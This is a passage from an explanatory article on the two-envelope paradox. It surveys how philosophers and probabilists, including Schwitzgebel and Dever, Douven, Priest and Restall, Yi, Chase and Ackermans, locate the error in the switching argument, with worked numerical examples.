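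Gill concludes from cases like this that "expectation value is no guide to decision". This is convincing for a policy of always swapping, because the supposed gain comes from events that almost never happen. It is less convincing for a player who has found $16, because the other envelope then holds either $8 or $32, and neither is a remote possibility.

Albers, Kooi and Schaafsma cite Broome, Clark and Shackel, and Christensen and Utts. The objection in Albers's thesis concerns the choice of numbers, not infinite averages, but one can infer further support for it from the gain formula. Under the nearly uninformative prior from one cent to $10 million, the player swaps any amount up to $10 million. If the envelopes hold ordinary sums, this player would swap whichever amount they saw, and so gains nothing on average from looking.

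## The view that the error lies in how the argument is worded

In the switching argument, the player values the other envelope by giving even odds to two amounts, 2A and A/2. If the argument is about a particular amount a, those odds are wrong. But Gill notes that philosophers more often think the player is working out what the other envelope is worth overall, before anyone knows what either envelope holds. On that reading the odds are right, because the player has an even chance of holding the smaller amount, so the mistake must be in the amounts. These writers look for the mistake in the meaning of "the amount in my envelope".

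### One letter for two averages

Suppose again that the player knows the envelopes hold $50 and $100. If the player holds the smaller amount, A is $50 and B is 2A. If the player holds the larger, A is $100 and B is A/2. B is therefore worth (1/2)·(2·50) + (1/2)·(100/2) = $75 on average. A stands for $50 in the first term and $100 in the second. Replacing A with its average, $75, in both terms gives the wrong answer, $93.75, which is 5/4 of $75.

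Schwitzgebel and Dever (2004), in *Using Variables Within the Expectation Formula*, give general conditions for calculating with an unknown amount as if it were a fixed number. The unknown must have the same average in every case the calculation distinguishes, and the payoff in each case must be a linear function of the unknown, such as twice the amount or the amount plus $2. The switching argument violates the first condition, because A is smaller on average when it is the lesser amount than when it is the greater. X meets both conditions, since its average is the same whichever envelope the player picked. Calculating with X therefore gives the right answer, 3X/2 for each envelope.

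The same mistake can occur without a second envelope. In one of their examples, an envelope is equally likely to hold $1, $2, $3 or $4. You can take $3.50 or open the envelope, which pays double its contents if it holds $1 or $2 and just its contents otherwise. Calling the contents X, you might value opening it at (1/2)·2X + (1/2)·X = 1.5X. X averages $2.50, which gives $3.75, so you open the envelope. But this calculation overstates the value because only the smaller amounts double. The four possible payments are $2, $4, $3 and $4, which average $3.25, less than the $3.50 you could have taken.

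The philosophers Frank Jackson, Peter Menzies and Graham Oppy had proposed a stricter test in 1994, under which the player may use the formula (1/2)·2A + (1/2)·(A/2) only if the odds are even for every possible value of A. Schwitzgebel and Dever think this test would also forbid good reasoning. Suppose you toss a coin, then draw a card marked 0, 2 or 4 after heads, or 1 or 3 after tails. After heads you win half the card's number in dollars, and after tails you win the number plus two. A 2 could only have come from heads, so the odds are not even for any particular card. But the cards average 2 in both cases, and a formula of the same kind gives the right value, $2.50.

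Both tests fail for the envelopes, and for the same reason. Gill points out that independence is symmetric, so if the chance of holding the smaller amount depends on A, then A depends on whether it is the smaller amount. Probabilists object to the assumption that this chance is independent of A, while philosophers object to the assumption that A is independent of whether it is the smaller amount.

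### Douven's appeal to symmetry

In *A Three-Step Solution to the Two-Envelope Paradox*, Douven (2007) gives the second envelope to a colleague. He first shows that the paradox depends on the quantity used in the calculation. Your average gain from swapping is a/4 only if you calculate it in terms of your own amount, a, and it is zero if you use the total in the two envelopes, as many of Nalebuff's readers did.

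Avoiding a paradox is not enough reason to prefer the total, so Douven gives another in the second step. Problems that are essentially the same should have the same solution. You and your colleague have the same information, but calculating in terms of a gives you an average gain of a/4 and your colleague one of −a/4. Calculating with the total gives you both the same average gain. The third step is that one player's gain is the other's loss, so any calculation that treats the two alike must give both an average gain of zero.

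This is a good argument for indifference, but it does less to explain how the error arises. Douven rejects the explanation that the error arises merely because *a* refers to different amounts in the two cases. If the envelopes differ by exactly $1, *a* still refers to different amounts, but you gain or lose $1 with equal probability, and the calculation using *a* correctly gives an expected gain of zero.

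Schwitzgebel and Dever's first condition fails in this example too, so it is sufficient for a right answer but not necessary. The two puzzles differ in how much weight A gets. When the envelopes differ by $1, B is A + 1 or A − 1, so A counts equally in both cases and the errors cancel. In the standard puzzle, A counts double when it is small and half when it is large. Using $75 for both $50 and $100 therefore overstates the first term by $25 and understates the second by only $6.25.

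### Different ways to fill the envelopes

Priest and Restall (2008), in *Envelopes and Indifference*, connect each calculation to a procedure that makes it correct:

- The organiser chooses an amount, tosses a coin to decide which envelope gets it, and puts double in the other. The player should calculate with the smaller amount and be indifferent.
- The organiser fills the player's envelope first and tosses a coin for the other, as in Nalebuff's game with Ali and Baba. The player should calculate with A and swap.
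- The organiser fills the other envelope first and tosses a coin for the player's. The player should calculate with B and keep.

The paradox comes from using the second calculation for the first procedure. Priest and Restall add that a player who doesn't know the procedure should be indifferent, since the three procedures favour neither envelope overall. Graham Priest presented the paper at the Australian National University with the subtitle "the definitive solution to the two-envelope paradox". Restall (2003) wrote on his website that the subtitle was not his idea.

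The last step of their argument is weak because nothing limits the organiser to three procedures. If the player gave every procedure equal probability, adding another that favours swapping would tip the balance towards swapping. A better argument pairs every possible procedure with its mirror image, in which the two envelopes change places. A player who picked an envelope at random has no reason to think either procedure in a pair more likely than the other, however many pairs there are.

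### Smullyan's version without probability

Raymond Smullyan restated the puzzle in 1992 without odds or averages. Yi, in *The Two-envelope Paradox With No Probability*, quotes his arguments for two contradictory propositions:

1. If you gain by swapping, you gain A, and if you lose, you lose A/2. So what you gain, if you gain, is greater than what you lose, if you lose.
2. The envelopes hold X and 2X. If you gain, you gain X, and if you lose, you lose X. So the two amounts are the same.

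Chase, in *The non-probabilistic two envelope paradox*, accepts only the second comparison. You can't both gain and lose, so at least one of the cases being compared is contrary to fact. If you hold $10 and the other envelope holds $20, you would gain $10 by swapping. If you had stood to lose, it would have been because you had picked the other envelope, and you would have lost $10.

Yi thinks both propositions are false. In the same example, "if I lose, I lose $5" follows from the fact that you hold $10, and "if I lose, I lose $10" follows from the fact that the amounts differ by $10. Yi accepts both statements and concludes that there is no single amount you lose if you lose, so neither of Smullyan's comparisons can be correct. This solution requires rejecting a principle that the philosophers Frank Ramsey and Robert Stalnaker both accepted: if something is possible, two contradictory statements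 about what happens if it is true can't both hold.

Yi reads these as ordinary "if" statements, not claims about what would have happened. For claims of the second kind, he thinks the answer depends on how the organiser chose the amounts. In each of these cases you hold $10 and the other envelope holds $20:

| How the organiser chose the amounts | Your loss from swapping if you had held more |
|---|---|
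| $10 in your envelope, then a coin toss for $5 or $20 in the other | $5 |
| One envelope with $10 and one with $20, then a coin toss to decide which is yours | $10 |
| A coin toss for $10 or $40 in your envelope, then another for $5 or $20 in the other | No single answer, but it might have been $20 |

The standard puzzle resembles the second case, because the player picks at random from two envelopes that the organiser has already filled. This supports Chase's comparison. Yi replies that the player might have been bound to pick a particular envelope, but a random pick rules that out.

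Even the right comparison of the possible gain and loss is not enough to decide whether to swap. If an organiser hands over the smaller amount nine times in ten, the player should swap, although the possible gain and loss are equal. Albers and colleagues therefore dismiss Smullyan's version. They argue that without probabilities or some other ingredient, his arguments give no reason to swap or to keep, so there is no paradox. They are right about the decision, but Smullyan's two propositions would contradict each other even if nobody had a decision to make, and that contradiction still needs an explanation like Chase's or Yi's.

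Langtry's *The Classical and Maximin Versions of the Two-Envelope Paradox* (2004) examines a rule for choosing by the worst outcome. If you measure outcomes by your own amount, A, keeping guarantees A while swapping may leave you with A/2, so you should keep. If you measure them by the other amount, B, swapping guarantees B while keeping may leave you with B/2, so you should swap. If you measure them by the total, the worst outcome is a third of the total either way. The conflict between these units therefore doesn't depend on probabilities. Langtry conjectures that the original switching argument also contains an error that has nothing to do with probability.

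### Is there a single faulty step?

Gill thinks the search for one faulty step is misguided, because an informal argument leaves out assumptions, and where the mistake lies depends on how they are filled in. Whoever wrote the switching argument got either the averages or the odds wrong, and nobody can tell which. Gill says philosophers who work on the puzzle without knowing elementary probability theory are "largely wasting their own time".

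Ackermans replies that one can state the philosophers' arguments formally and that doing so improves the diagnosis. The error in the simplest version is to confuse the actual amount in the envelope with its expected value. In another version, the ratio B/A does average 1.25, and the error is to take this as a reason to swap. If the envelopes hold $50 and $100, swapping gains 100 per cent or loses 50 per cent, an average gain of 25 per cent. But the gain and the loss are both $50, and the percentages differ only because they are of different starting amounts.

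A third version uses x as a name for whatever amount the chosen envelope holds, and considers only the possibilities that the other envelope holds 2x or x/2. The philosophy of language is relevant here, because someone can be certain that Ursula von der Leyen is a woman and still be unsure whether the President of the European Commission is, if they don't know that the two are the same person. Similarly, the player can be certain that the other envelope holds 2x or x/2 without knowing what number x is. Ackermans accepts the calculation but denies that it should guide the player's decision. It leaves out the player's uncertainty about x, which matters because x tends to be larger when swapping would lose money.

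Ackermans concludes that complex considerations about language are "not needed". He also proves that a player can safely compare amounts measured in a varying unit if two conditions hold. Both measured amounts must be constant within each case that the calculation distinguishes, and the unit must have the same finite, non-zero average in every case. The average must be finite because, if A's average is infinite both when A is the smaller amount and when it is the larger, the two averages are formally equal. Schwitzgebel and Dever avoid this problem by assuming the averages are finite.

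These results make the diagnosis more exact, but they also support Gill's main point. Ackermans needs a different diagnosis for each version, and the original wording doesn't determine which version is right.

### A player who finds $100

If the player opens the envelope and finds $100, A is $100 whether it is the smaller amount or the larger, so Schwitzgebel and Dever's conditions hold and the wording is no longer at fault. With even odds, the other envelope has an expected value of $125, as in the switching argument, and anyone who rejects that figure has to reject the even odds.

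The calculations for sealed envelopes no longer work. The smaller amount is $100 in one case and $50 in the other, and the total is $300 or $150, so neither can serve as a common unit. The decision still depends on whether the player has more than a 1/3 chance of holding the smaller amount.

Most of these writers deliberately set aside the version in which the player opens the envelope. Schwitzgebel and Dever say that it requires "a very different treatment". Douven cites the 2005 article by Albers, Kooi and Schaafsma for that version, and explains that looking breaks the symmetry on which his own solution depends. In his blog post *The Two Envelope Paradox* (2007), Schwitzgebel says that he is interested in the sealed case, but he agrees with a reader that a player who sees an amount and thinks the odds are even should swap.

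Priest and Restall consider an opened envelope, in which the player finds $10. If the prior makes it certain that the envelopes hold $5 and $10, the other one holds $5. If it makes it certain that they hold $10 and $20, the other one holds $20. Both priors fit everything the player knows, and the player has no basis for choosing between them or averaging them. Albers and colleagues raise the same objection to the Bayesian solutions, which depend on an unknown distribution f. They think the really interesting part of the problem is that nobody knows anything about f, or even whether it exists.
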